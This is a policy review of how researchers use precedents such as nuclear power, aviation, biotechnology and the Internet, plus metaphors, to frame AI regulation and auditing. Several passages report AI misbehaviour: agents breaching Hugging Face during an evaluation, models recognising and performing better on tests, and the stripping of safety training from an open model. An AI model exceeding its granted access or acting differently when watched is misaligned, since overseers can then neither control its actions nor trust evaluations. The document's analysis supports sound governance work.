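1. Ask whether the audit is critical, meaning that the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or checking is expensive. If so, the auditor must be independent of the company. A company may choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks well and the test is standard.
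2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could get them. Private firms are better placed when there are many audits and none needs sensitive information.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that has the qualities the first two steps call for.

Unlike Vermeer, they rate AI on the same features as the precedents. But their range for AI runs from just above credit ratings to above every industry in the table, so the overall comparison is largely inconclusive. Their ratings of separate kinds of AI audit are more informative. Private firms under public supervision could check a company's management and most of its security, and run benchmarks that need only a model's answers. Public bodies, or specialists they appoint, should be directly involved in tests that bear on national security and need access to a model's inner workings.

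This conclusion depends on policymakers agreeing that the risks are high. That condition seems right, so someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as a radio could follow the same rule and leave nearly everything to private testers.

### Testing a model for help with biological weapons

A developer with a new frontier model may want to know whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A pandemic would mostly harm people who never used the model, and nobody knows exactly how much help would be too much. The results are also sensitive, because a transcript of a successful test is partly instructions. On step one, this audit is about as critical as any could be.

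Step two is harder because expertise is split between the developer, whose engineers know the model, and governments, which have biologists with security clearances and knowledge of past weapons programmes. There are few frontier models, so a public body could plausibly test every one. The answer to step three is therefore a public team with appointed specialists. Stein and colleagues suggest that such teams could include senior people from the developer, who would help but shouldn't judge the result.

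The rule would probably divide the testing between private firms and a public body. A private firm could run a multiple-choice test of virology knowledge, which is cheap and automated, if the questions stayed secret. The public body would run the tests in which experts spend weeks trying to extract a working plan from a model with its safeguards off.

Eleven specialists gave Stein and colleagues estimates of the staff needed to test AI models. If the risks prove high, they expected expert testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to need 10 to 100 people for a month per model, or 17 to 167 full-time staff for 20 new models a year. Experiments measuring how much a model's help improves people's performance could need as many again. The study's overall estimate of hundreds of public employees therefore looks reasonable. It is also better supported than the estimates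 from the study's other method, which scales up existing regulators by industry revenue. Scaling up from the roughly 40 people who oversee nuclear cybersecurity, for example, gives a figure of as many as 2,000 for AI.

Stein and colleagues leave out what happens after the audit, to keep the paper short. This is a serious omission for this task, because if the team finds that the model gives real help, somebody needs the legal power to delay its release, and the rule doesn't specify who.

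### Private regulators with a public one behind them

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a larger role for private bodies. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into rules, and that industry self-regulation doesn't make companies answerable to the public. Governments would instead require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. Clark works for Anthropic and Hadfield had an affiliation with OpenAI, both of which would be customers in this market.

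Companies could shop for the most lenient private regulator, much as banks shopped for favorable credit ratings. The government would also have to tell good private regulators from bad ones, which takes some of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark think governments lack.

Nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has close links with the industry's mutual insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the institute an unusually effective example of self-regulation, and stresses that federal regulators were an important check on the industry.

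AI companies might find it hard to share safety lessons the way nuclear operators did. Nuclear operators mostly didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing, and all of them expected to suffer if one plant melted down. AI developers compete with one another, and each gains if a rival has to slow down, though they might still share an interest in preventing a disaster that would bring harsh rules on all of them.

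### Microsoft's eight domains

In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gathered outside experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, bank stress testing, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. The experts wrote case studies, and Microsoft drew its own conclusions in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025).

Microsoft reports that the experts agreed that every testing regime trades safety against other aims such as speed and innovation, and that early design choices are hard to reverse. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals have strict tests before release, which give strong assurance but cost a lot and adapt slowly. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more flexible, and regulators there may use a test to learn about a risk without treating a bad result as a violation.

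In Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard, a policy director at the company, contrasts software with drugs. Software has had less testing before sale, which she suggests may be why companies have come to rely on outside researchers who report flaws, sometimes for a reward. Drug regulators, she says, put so much into the test before sale that required monitoring afterwards doesn't always happen. She points to the incentives that a test for market entry creates and to regulators' limited resources. A government that builds a strict test for new AI models should therefore set aside money for later monitoring at the start, or the test may use up the whole budget.

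Microsoft describes how AI compares with the eight fields but does not rate them on a common scale. It says no analogy fits perfectly, but finds genome editing and nanoscience especially instructive because they are also general-purpose technologies whose risks depend on the application. For example, a nanoparticle in a building material poses different risks from one in a medicine. Microsoft therefore wants more testing of finished products in the settings where people use them, as well as tests of the underlying models.

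The company sells AI models and tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Flexible rules aimed at particular uses would suit a seller of general-purpose tools because some of the burden would fall on its customers. The company also says the project has shaped its contributions to public policy discussions. That doesn't make the advice wrong, since outside experts wrote the case studies and the finding about neglected monitoring weakens the case for fixing problems after release.

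The advice to test AI in context is not much help with biological weapons, though. A terrorist wouldn't be using the model in a setting that a company had chosen and tested, and might get help from a general assistant that had passed every check for use in schools. Tests in context work for harms from ordinary use, but assessing the risk of misuse requires testing the model itself.

### Can a regulator say in advance what is safe?

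All this testing requires a definition of what counts as a pass. In the aviation study for Microsoft's collection, Alp explains that testing is closely linked to showing compliance, and that the regulations largely define what an aircraft is and how companies make one. An inspector can check a wing against a written strength requirement, but there is no such requirement for a chatbot's judgement.

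Judge and colleagues centre their comparison with aviation and nuclear power on whether a technology can be directly analysed, specified and audited against a rule. Governments successfully delegated oversight of those two industries to expert agencies. For AI systems that learn from data, none of this is possible, because their behaviour emerges from training and not from an engineer's design. AI therefore sits on the same dimension as the precedents, but at the opposite end.

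They still want to keep the expert agency. They propose containing the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research on designs whose safety people can prove, and make five recommendations:

- one authority with consolidated powers
- licensing
- compulsory disclosure about training data and modelling
- formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified
- the capacity to intervene rapidly

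Formal verification still requires someone to specify what the system must never do, precisely enough for a proof. That may be possible for a rule such as "send no data outside this network", but it is much harder for "don't help a terrorist", since the same paragraph about a virus can help a terrorist or a vaccine researcher. Rapid intervention would be useful sooner, at least for models that run on the developer's own computers, because a regulator could order the developer to switch them off.

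The objection seems weaker when AI is compared with medicine than with aviation. The FDA specifies what evidence a company must produce, not what a safe molecule looks like. The evidence usually comes from controlled trials that measure an agreed outcome, and the agency then weighs benefits against side effects. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a regulator could likewise run experiments on an AI model without understanding it.

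These comparisons also have limits. A drug has an approved use and dose, and it doesn't behave better because it is in a trial, whereas a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical research and civil aviation as precedents for independent review and incident reporting, but acknowledges that AI capability changes too fast for pre-deployment tests to stay current. It adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about a clinical outcome or an airworthiness standard.

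Another option is to require developers to argue that their systems are safe. In the nuclear, car and aviation industries, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments to a regulator that a particular design is safe enough. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) notes that people at Britain's AI Safety Institute have discussed extending the method to frontier AI, though many questions remain open. The regulator then only has to find flaws in the argument, but it still needs enough expertise to do so.

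Stein and colleagues treat limited knowledge as a reason for public bodies to do more. In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, they say, officials learned from continued access to companies, wrote more standard guidelines, and over time let private auditors take on work. AI testing may be at an early stage of the same process. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* explained how to design, run and debug automated tests. Under Stein and colleagues' rule, private firms should take over such tests sooner than the expert probing needed to assess biological weapons risks.

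### When the test should happen

Requiring approval before sale doesn't protect anyone from what happens during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI told European regulators as well as the public about the breach, and that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

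Older industries have dealt with this by requiring permission for the experiment. An aircraft maker needs a special FAA certificate before its first test flight, and even a test reactor needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to be built and run. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites both cases in its argument about companies' internal use of AI. It treats dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides as closer precedents, because their harms spread widely and quickly and are hard to undo. The harm from a crash or a reactor accident is usually more local.

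The test flight is still a good model for one part of AI regulation, which is limiting the damage from failures during testing. A flight permit normally keeps early flights away from cities and allows only essential crew aboard. An equivalent for AI would require developers to run dangerous evaluations on isolated computers and to show a regulator beforehand that the isolation works. The regulator wouldn't need to judge whether the model was safe, which is what it is least able to do.

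UC Today's *The New Standard* reports that Microsoft, Google and xAI have backed government testing before release in 2026. It is easier to support testing than to accept that an official may block a product because of the result. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, the US standards agency, NIST, asks reviewers how its approach would fit with testing in particular sectors and outside AI. NIST put the specific test methods in an appendix, partly because some of them are not yet mature.

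## Reviews that classify the analogies used for AI

Two reviews examine the comparisons themselves. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), by Matthijs Maas, who also co-wrote the survey of proposed institutions, lists 55 things that people have compared AI to. Hatz studied only the comparison with nuclear technology and concluded that a precedent can be useful without closely resembling AI. That raises doubts about frameworks like Vermeer's, which rate how closely precedents resemble AI.

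### Fifty-five analogies, few of them precedents

Maas sorted the analogies by the aspect of AI that each one describes.

| Group | Rows | Examples | What one of them brings to officials' attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | 13 | Software, black box, brain, alien | Black box: nobody can explain the system or answer for it |
| How AI works | 9 | Agent, evolutionary process, autocomplete | Agent: it pursues goals that may differ from its owner's |
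| How people relate to it | 10 | Tool, animal, slave, legal person | Animal: who is liable for harm, and whether it deserves protection |
| How people use it | 15 | Companion, judge, weapon, electricity | Judge: due process and bias |
| Its side effects | 9 | Pollutant, source of legal uncertainty | Environmental pollutant: the energy that training consumes |

The rows add up to 56, one more than Maas's total. The difference hardly matters because the groups are loose. For example, "new economic paradigm" is classed as a use of AI, while "revolutionary technology" is classed as a side effect.

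Very few of these analogies are precedents a regulator could study, meaning an earlier technology, treaty, institution or industry with a record of governance. Strictly, only three qualify: weapons of mass destruction, nuclear weapons, and the row that groups electricity with fire and the internal combustion engine. Software and information technology don't count, because AI already belongs to both. Including analogies that borrow an existing body of law, such as consumer products, pollutants, animals, companies with legal personality, and advisers who owe duties to their clients, would bring the total to about ten.

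None of the rows is a treaty or an international organisation, which Maas discusses separately as indirect analogies. Someone who proposes an IAEA for AI is also comparing AI with nuclear material, whether or not they mean to. The list is therefore of little use for finding an arrangement to copy, but more useful for checking what else a proposal assumes.

### Electricity or nuclear weapons

The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's work, opens with the question of whether AI is a "critical strategic asset" or a "generally enabling technology". The two frames lead to quite different policies.

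People who call AI the new electricity think of it as a generally enabling technology. According to Maas, this frame emphasises that AI is useful almost everywhere, that large suppliers have an advantage, and that the gains may go to owners of capital more than to workers. An official who adopts this frame will probably ask who lacks access and whether one supplier is becoming too powerful. Subsidies for data centres, training for workers and competition law follow naturally, and selling advanced chips abroad looks like ordinary trade.

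Under the strategic-asset frame, which is modeled on nuclear weapons, the same official would see selling chips abroad as giving a rival the ingredients of a weapon, and would want export controls, protection for model weights and perhaps a government-run project.

Both frames fit some facts about AI, so a government can hold both at once, and its trade and defence ministries can then disagree about the same shipment. But neither frame includes the possibility of an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, since power lines and warheads have no goals. An official who knew only these two frames would have been badly prepared when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Maas's list also includes that risk, under "agent" and "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk".

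Maas's table lists what each frame emphasises but seldom what it hides. One of the few exceptions is "black box", which conveys that AI is opaque but can also make people forget that humans chose the data and the objectives. A column for what each frame hides would have been valuable, because people who choose a metaphor usually know what they want to emphasise but may never have thought about what it leaves out.

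### Five stages at which a metaphor can shape policy

Maas draws on research in technology law to describe five points at which the choice of metaphor can make a difference.

1. Invention and investment. In the early 1950s Soviet ideologues attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools for thinking rather than as machines that might think, and their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The United States was by then spending $1 billion on a programme for machines that think.
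2. Academic study. The terms people use affect which disciplines take an interest. The comparison between software code and legal text, for instance, encouraged lawyers to study what code does to society.
3. The political agenda. Vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines. Similar language about "killer robots" has achieved less.
4. The making of policy. If officials think of AI as a product, they will probably reach for product safety law, which does little about risks that arise during development.
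5. Legislation and the courts. Judges often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones.

The effect of an analogy is easiest to see in the courts, because a judge has to put a case in one category or another. Section 230 of a 1996 American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer might share some of that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but could be liable for every unlawful or defamatory answer if the chatbot creates its own content.

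Maas's clearest example from Internet policy is the word "cyberspace". For more than a decade the US military treated the Internet as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and outer space. *What's in a Name?* (2020) traces this language through American strategy documents and concludes that the metaphor was essential to expanding the military's role in cybersecurity, and that some interests within the Defense Department used it to support the creation of US Cyber Command. The command now has more than 6,000 people. The Cipher Brief's *Cyber warfare beyond domains* highlights 2010, when Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn had the department declare cyberspace a domain of warfare.

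The dates suggest that declaration played a more modest role. The defence secretary had ordered the creation of the command in June 2009. The metaphor was older, since the National Military Strategy of 2004 had already listed cyberspace among the domains. Officials who wanted a new command could therefore argue that if the Internet is a place where wars happen, somebody has to command the forces there. They had other reasons too, including a serious infection of classified military networks in 2008, and might well have got their command without the metaphor. It may have mattered more in deciding who would be in charge, because a civilian agency has a weaker claim to a battlefield than to a network of privately owned cables and servers.

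### Experiments on how people respond to descriptions of AI

Historical cases like this one can't show what would have happened if people had used other words. Several recent experiments test parts of the claim directly.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation in one of two versions, which gave the same information with or without human terms, such as how models "think". The researchers compared changes in opinion on 13 measures, including who is responsible for harm and whether people might lose control of AI. When they combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured no real difference between the two versions on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

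A smaller group read articles about catastrophic risk, including one that warned AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions on testing differed before and after the reading.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed 470 people either no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video were more inclined to think the models had mental capacities, such as having intentions. The result held up nine months later in a second study of 604 people, in which those who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on answers that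 contradicted themselves.

The evidence conflicts on whether the words used to describe AI affect how people assign responsibility for harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Petersen and Almor that calling AI an agent or an instrument changes how people divide the blame between a system and its creators. Hou and colleagues tested subtler changes of wording and found no such effect.

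Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that Americans who read a positive account of AI's environmental effects became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, found that stories about AI's effects persuaded American state legislators as much as expert information did.

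The pattern is fairly consistent. New information or a new overall picture of AI can change opinions within an hour, while new words for the same facts mostly don't. An explicit comparison with nuclear weapons makes a claim about how dangerous AI is, so it can probably change opinions. Labels such as "cyberspace" or "frontier model" are closer to wording, and Maas's case is weaker for them. But he describes what happens when institutions use a term for years, and Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure might have effects that don't appear in a single session.

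The EU's AI Act suggests that an analogy can be influential without appearing as a metaphor. The Act draws on product safety law, but Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, reports that people who studied the Act's language found only bland metaphors such as journey, war and tool.

### Why Maas does not rank the analogies

Maas says that his aim is neither to recommend one metaphor nor to dismiss another. In his view an analogy can't really be wrong. It can only be more or less tenuous, and more or less suitable for a given purpose or set of values. A defence ministry may learn something from thinking of AI as a weapon, while a consumer regulator worried about lonely teenagers will get further by thinking of it as a companion. He would rather improve the way people choose analogies than find the best one, and he suggests questions for them to ask:

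- Which features of AI does the metaphor bring out, and does it describe them well?
- Which features does it hide, and what happens if policymakers overlook them?
- What other metaphors could describe the same features?
- Which policies, coalitions and regulators does it favour?

This seems right about purposes, but an analogy can also be factually wrong. One of Maas's own examples comes from lawsuits over AI image generators, in which the artists' lawyers called the software a collage tool that stores compressed copies of its training images. Critics answered that the models store no such copies, and preferred to compare them to an art inspector who measures every picture. Whether a model contains copies is a question of fact, and the evidence doesn't entirely support either side, since researchers have extracted near-copies of a small number of training images from one such model. People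 can therefore reject some analogies on the evidence and choose among the rest according to their purpose.

Lawmakers also cannot escape the problem by replacing analogies with a precise definition. Maas describes how a legal term can stop matching the thing that lawmakers cared about. In the 1990s, American export controls defined "high-performance computers" by thresholds that assumed the technology would change far less than it did. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could send a warhead through space without technically putting it in orbit. AI rules that apply above a fixed amount of computing power could fail in either way, by catching ordinary models or missing dangerous ones.

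### How Hatz chose her 43 works

Hatz covers a single analogy in more depth than Maas, who covers many briefly. For her review, now a chapter in a 2026 handbook on the global governance of AI, she searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for "artificial intelligence" paired with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation", "IAEA" and "CERN". She read the titles, abstracts and introductions of the results, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected.

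To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalries. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only called for existing law to cover particular uses, such as autonomous weapons.

These rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but they make the sample lean towards people who found the comparison useful. Someone who studied nuclear history and decided that it had nothing to teach about AI would probably have made no recommendations, and so not have qualified. Hatz also searched only for works in English. Russian and Chinese scholars may draw other lessons from the Baruch Plan, which Moscow rejected, and an AI agreement would need their governments' consent.

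### Four uses of one history

The works fall into four areas, according to the problem that their authors wanted to solve.

- The early years of a transformative technology. Katja Grace studied Leó Szilárd, a physicist who tried, before the bomb existed, to persuade his colleagues to keep research on fission secret. His success was limited or ambiguous at best. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can itself do harm, because it damages deliberation inside an organisation and trust outside it.
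- International security and strategy. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues combined ideas from nuclear arms races with ideas from races for patents. In their model, spending more on safety can increase the overall danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.
- International institutions and agreements. Mauricio Baker concludes from the history of arms control that checking compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than checking nuclear agreements, provided that governments concentrate on chips and start preparing early. The study by Wasil and colleagues belongs here too.
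- Domestic safety regulation. Cristian Trout looks at nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator of a plant responsible for an accident, limits what it must pay and requires it to carry insurance. Another author suggests that AI developers decide in advance which incidents they will have to report.

Hatz finds the domestic studies quite optimistic that governments can adapt proven methods. She also notices that earlier works on nuclear history concentrated on the 1940s, when scientists first saw what was coming, while more recent ones concentrate on inspections and treaties. She suspects that AI is changing quickly enough for a different part of nuclear history to become the most relevant before researchers finish writing about the current one.

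### The case against rating resemblance

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually point to how AI differs from nuclear technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology.

Hatz accepts the differences but denies that they settle the matter. Her central finding is that researchers mostly use nuclear history for purposes that don't require close similarity. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and strategic stability to describe a rivalry and how it differs from the Cold War. They also draw warnings from it and use it to widen the range of policies people will consider. For example, Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt in the 1940s, which makes an equally ambitious proposal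 for AI harder to dismiss as absurd.

This is a serious objection to the frameworks that rate resemblance. If a table rates nuclear technology as a poor match for AI, readers will naturally set that precedent aside, and with it all three of these uses. Hatz adds that people can even learn from the differences. Critics of an IAEA for AI, for example, worked out why inspectors would struggle with software by studying a precedent that didn't fit.

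She accepts that the three uses benefit from "some minimal commonality" between the two domains but doesn't say how much or what kind. Both the amount and the kind differ for each use.

Analogies used to widen the range of policies under consideration need the least resemblance to AI. If serious people once proposed a policy, it can be considered for AI, whatever it was originally meant to govern. That doesn't mean it would work, and the nuclear proposals in question failed. Governments won't necessarily listen, either. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the openness to such proposals between 1944 and 1951 partly to the bomb's spectacular effect, and AI has had no comparable event.

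Borrowing a concept for AI requires a closer resemblance to the precedent than Hatz suggests, because each concept works only under certain conditions. Threats deter an attack only if the victim can tell who is responsible and can still retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues, who adapted deterrence to AI, therefore have to assume that a state would notice a rival's dangerous project in time to sabotage it. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), suggests that the kind of norm that produced the taboo on nuclear weapons could also stigmatise unethical uses of AI. But that taboo forbids a single unmistakable act, while unethical uses of AI are varied and often hard to see. FIIA also warns that leaders who think of AI as an arms race are likely to compete harder and take more risks, so a concept that fits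 badly can do harm.

### What a warning has to share with its precedent

Warnings are the most important of the three uses because they are advice against something a government might otherwise have done. Hatz groups warnings that a policy failed before and may fail again with warnings that a policy worked before but won't work for AI. Both kinds require knowing which feature of the old case produced the result and whether AI has it.

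The Baruch Plan is hard to draw lessons from because its failure has several possible causes. Boudreaux and colleagues blame Soviet fear of permanent American dominance, but Zaidi and Dafoe also mention Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If American dominance was the main cause, the warning applies only partly to an AI agreement between the United States and China. Only the United States had the bomb in 1946, whereas both countries already build powerful AI models, so a freeze would preserve a lead rather than a monopoly. If sovereignty was the main cause, the warning applies in full, because foreign inspectors would be as unwelcome in a data centre as in a uranium plant. Nobody can test these causes separately. Hatz recognises this limitation and cites Zaidi and Dafoe's point that a single case is a very small sample.

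*Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of AI*, by historians at RWTH Aachen, points out that states built the nuclear regime from the measures they could agree on, which were not necessarily the most reliable ones. A weakness in the regime may therefore result from a bargain in the 1960s rather than from the properties of uranium, in which case it would be a mistake to treat it as a lesson about dangerous technology in general.

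Hatz is right that overall resemblance is a poor test of whether a precedent is useful, but resemblance in the feature that caused the outcome still matters. American controls on encryption leaked because anyone could copy and run the software. An open-weight model that runs on a home computer shares that feature, so controls on it could leak too, even if AI differs from encryption in every other way. That warning has much less force for a model that never leaves its developer's servers.

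## How the frameworks differ, and what they say about AI in late 2026

The main frameworks differ in the cases they compare, the features they record, and whether they judge AI by the same features.

| Framework | What it compares | Dimensions or categories | Type of rating | Is AI rated? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Chan (2017) | Four military technologies | Destructive potential, cost, complexity, civil and military overlap, difficulty of monitoring | High to low; success or failure on three US goals | Yes | Manage military AI, since broad bans won't hold; fund safety bodies |
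| Baum and colleagues (2022) | Four global risks | One feature that each shares with AI | None | No | Win over people who stand to lose |
| Ho and colleagues (2023) | Models for new international bodies | Eight functions, four goals | Yes, no or maybe | No; the ratings concern international action | Four possible bodies, all with open questions |
| Institute for Law & AI, on institutions (2023) | 59 institutions and 49 proposals | Seven functions | None | No | No ranking |
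| Maas, on metaphors (2023) | 55 analogies | Five aspects of AI | None | No | Choose by purpose and check what each metaphor hides |
| Klein and Patrick (2024) | International institutions | Four functions | None | In prose | Expect a regime complex |
| *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) | Nine auditing regimes | Seven features | 1 to 3, averaged | Yes, as a range | Public bodies should take part in safety-critical tests |
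| Vermeer (2024) | Four technologies | Four features | Yes or no | In prose | Depends on which of three kinds of AI arrives |
| Black and colleagues (2024) | Eleven domains | No fixed set | None | In prose | Build trust first, negotiate checks later |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Five security agreements | Purpose, powers, governance, non-compliance | None | No | Verification is essential |
| Judge and colleagues (2025) | Aviation and nuclear power | Whether people can specify and audit the technology | None | In prose | One expert authority with power to license |
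| Microsoft (2025) | Eight regulated fields | No fixed set | None | In prose | Test models, and also products in use |
| Hatz (2025) | 43 works on the nuclear precedent | Four problem areas | None | In prose | A precedent can help without close resemblance |

### Nuclear governance is in all of them

All thirteen frameworks include nuclear technology or a treaty or institution that governs it, and eight include aviation. But they don't provide thirteen separate findings that the nuclear case is relevant. Vermeer picked it because people were already proposing an IAEA for AI, the Institute for Law & AI collected it from other people's proposals, and Hatz chose to study only nuclear precedents. Once a precedent is famous, researchers have a reason to include it, and each study that does gives its advocates another source to cite.

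Only four of the frameworks contain a full table of ratings, and only *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Merlin Stein and colleagues, uses numbers. It takes a plain average of seven features, so a 1 for press coverage cancels out a 3 for harm to outsiders. None of the frameworks in the table gives some dimensions more weight than others, though most governments would surely care more about harm than about press coverage.

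It is also hard to know how far another person would have agreed with the ratings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares AI governance arrangements already in operation, uses a method from political science called structured, focused comparison. The researcher asks the same questions of every case and looks only at the chosen dimensions. The paper cites established programmes for comparing governments as an example of what testing several raters against one another can achieve. The four tables of ratings would benefit from such testing. Two people would probably agree that a government can seize uranium, but they might well disagree about whether AI is complex or whether an international body would help with safety research.

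Some kinds of case rarely appear in these frameworks. Few of the researchers look closely at industries that concealed the danger of their own products, though Baum and colleagues do so with fossil fuels. Social media gets little attention outside Black and colleagues' study and Stein and colleagues' discussion of an auditing regime for online platforms. No framework lists prestige as a dimension, although Hatz reviews a study by Joslyn Barnhart that uses the Space Race to show how much the desire for prestige can drive competition between states.

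Some of the neglected precedents look useful for particular tasks. The Institute for Law & AI names two that are relevant to proposals for a registry of advanced AI chips: the database of import and export reports under the treaty on trade in endangered species, and the International Maritime Organization's role in registering ships. When the exporting and importing countries both report a shipment, regulators can find mismatches to investigate by comparing the reports, without entering a data centre.

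*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* helps fill another gap, AI's own record of governance, but it leaves out China's rules because assessing them fairly would have required reading regulations in Chinese. Hatz's search was also limited to English, so both works provide little evidence from China, one of the two leading AI powers.

### Genetic engineering, dual-use or not

The frameworks sometimes give the same precedent opposite ratings, most clearly with biotechnology. Vermeer rates genetic engineering as not dual-use, while Allen and Chan treat biotechnology as a military technology.

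The two assessments differ partly because Vermeer rates genetic engineering at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, while Allen and Chan's profile runs to 2017. The rest of the difference arises because Vermeer excludes biological weapons from genetic engineering, citing the international prohibition on them.

The prohibition is a poor reason for a "no" on dual use. A ban commits states, but it doesn't change what a laboratory can make. By the same reasoning, chemistry would have stopped being dual-use in 1997, when the chemical weapons treaty took effect. The narrower unit is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to learn from Asilomar, but a reader who sees only the table could conclude that nobody needs to worry about the military uses of biology.

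Allen and Chan also judge governments' handling of biological risk differently from Wasil and colleagues, though both judgements fit the facts. Wasil and colleagues are concerned with a treaty's ability to catch cheating, and they present the Biological Weapons Convention as having failed to detect a huge Soviet programme. Allen and Chan grade a single government's policy, American management of catastrophic risk from biotechnology, as a partial success.

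### The Internet before and after cyberattacks

Vermeer gives the early Internet a "no" for risks to safety or security, while Allen and Chan, writing just after the WannaCry attack of 2017, grade American management of catastrophic risk from cyber technology a partial failure.

Anyone using the Internet as a model for AI has to choose between these dates, and Vermeer gives a reason not to choose the early one. He notes that people foresaw AI's dangers to human safety and national security from the start, but mostly didn't foresee such dangers from the Internet. So a government that copied the hands-off policy of the 1980s for AI could not claim the same ignorance of the dangers if AI caused harm.

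### Has nuclear governance worked?

Vermeer calls nuclear governance mostly successful, while Allen and Chan grade it a partial failure on catastrophic risk. They hardly disagree about the history. Vermeer acknowledges that the risk of nuclear war remains, that the established powers keep modernising their arsenals, and that North Korea went on to build a bomb. But he judges success mainly by how far weapons spread, and Allen and Chan were grading how close the world came to catastrophe.

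Vermeer's judgement is also kinder because his definition of governance failure requires a breach of existing controls. For most of the Cold War, no rule stopped the superpowers from building enormous arsenals, so the build-up doesn't count as a failure. By that definition, a world with no rules can't have a governance failure.

Which of these verdicts matters more for AI depends on the risk one fears. A government worried about many states or groups acquiring dangerous models can take some encouragement from the nuclear case. One worried about an accident or a reckless race among the few leading developers should look at Allen and Chan's grade, because limiting the number of nuclear-armed states did not make those states safe.

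### Two models to rate

Anyone who rates AI also has to fix the period, the goal and the unit. Here the period is late 2026, the goal is to prevent large-scale harm to anyone, and there are two units. One is a frontier model that stays on its developer's servers, and the other is a leading open-weight model. On Vermeer's four dimensions, the most defensible ratings are these:

| | Frontier model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model | What informed people dispute |
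|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to safety or security | Yes | Yes | How much an open model adds to what criminals could already do |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | No, once someone has released it | Whether cheaper training will let others catch up |
| Physical assets that a government can control | Yes | No | Whether chip controls will last; whether rented servers count |

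**Risks.** The evidence for the frontier model is stronger than it was when Vermeer wrote. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 added evidence of risk from accidents as well as misuse.

An open-weight model can do less than the best closed model of the same date, but its users can remove its safeguards. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The developer also can't watch for misuse or close an account. Anthropic found and banned the accounts behind the 2025 attacks, which nobody could have done if the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

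The "yes" for open models is more contested, because defenders benefit too. Security teams can run an open model on confidential data, and researchers can examine its inner workings. Mozilla's signatories made this argument in 2023. It is a good argument for most software but weaker for biology, where defenders need months to make a vaccine and can't just install a patch.

**Dual use.** In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Open models also have military uses. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model.

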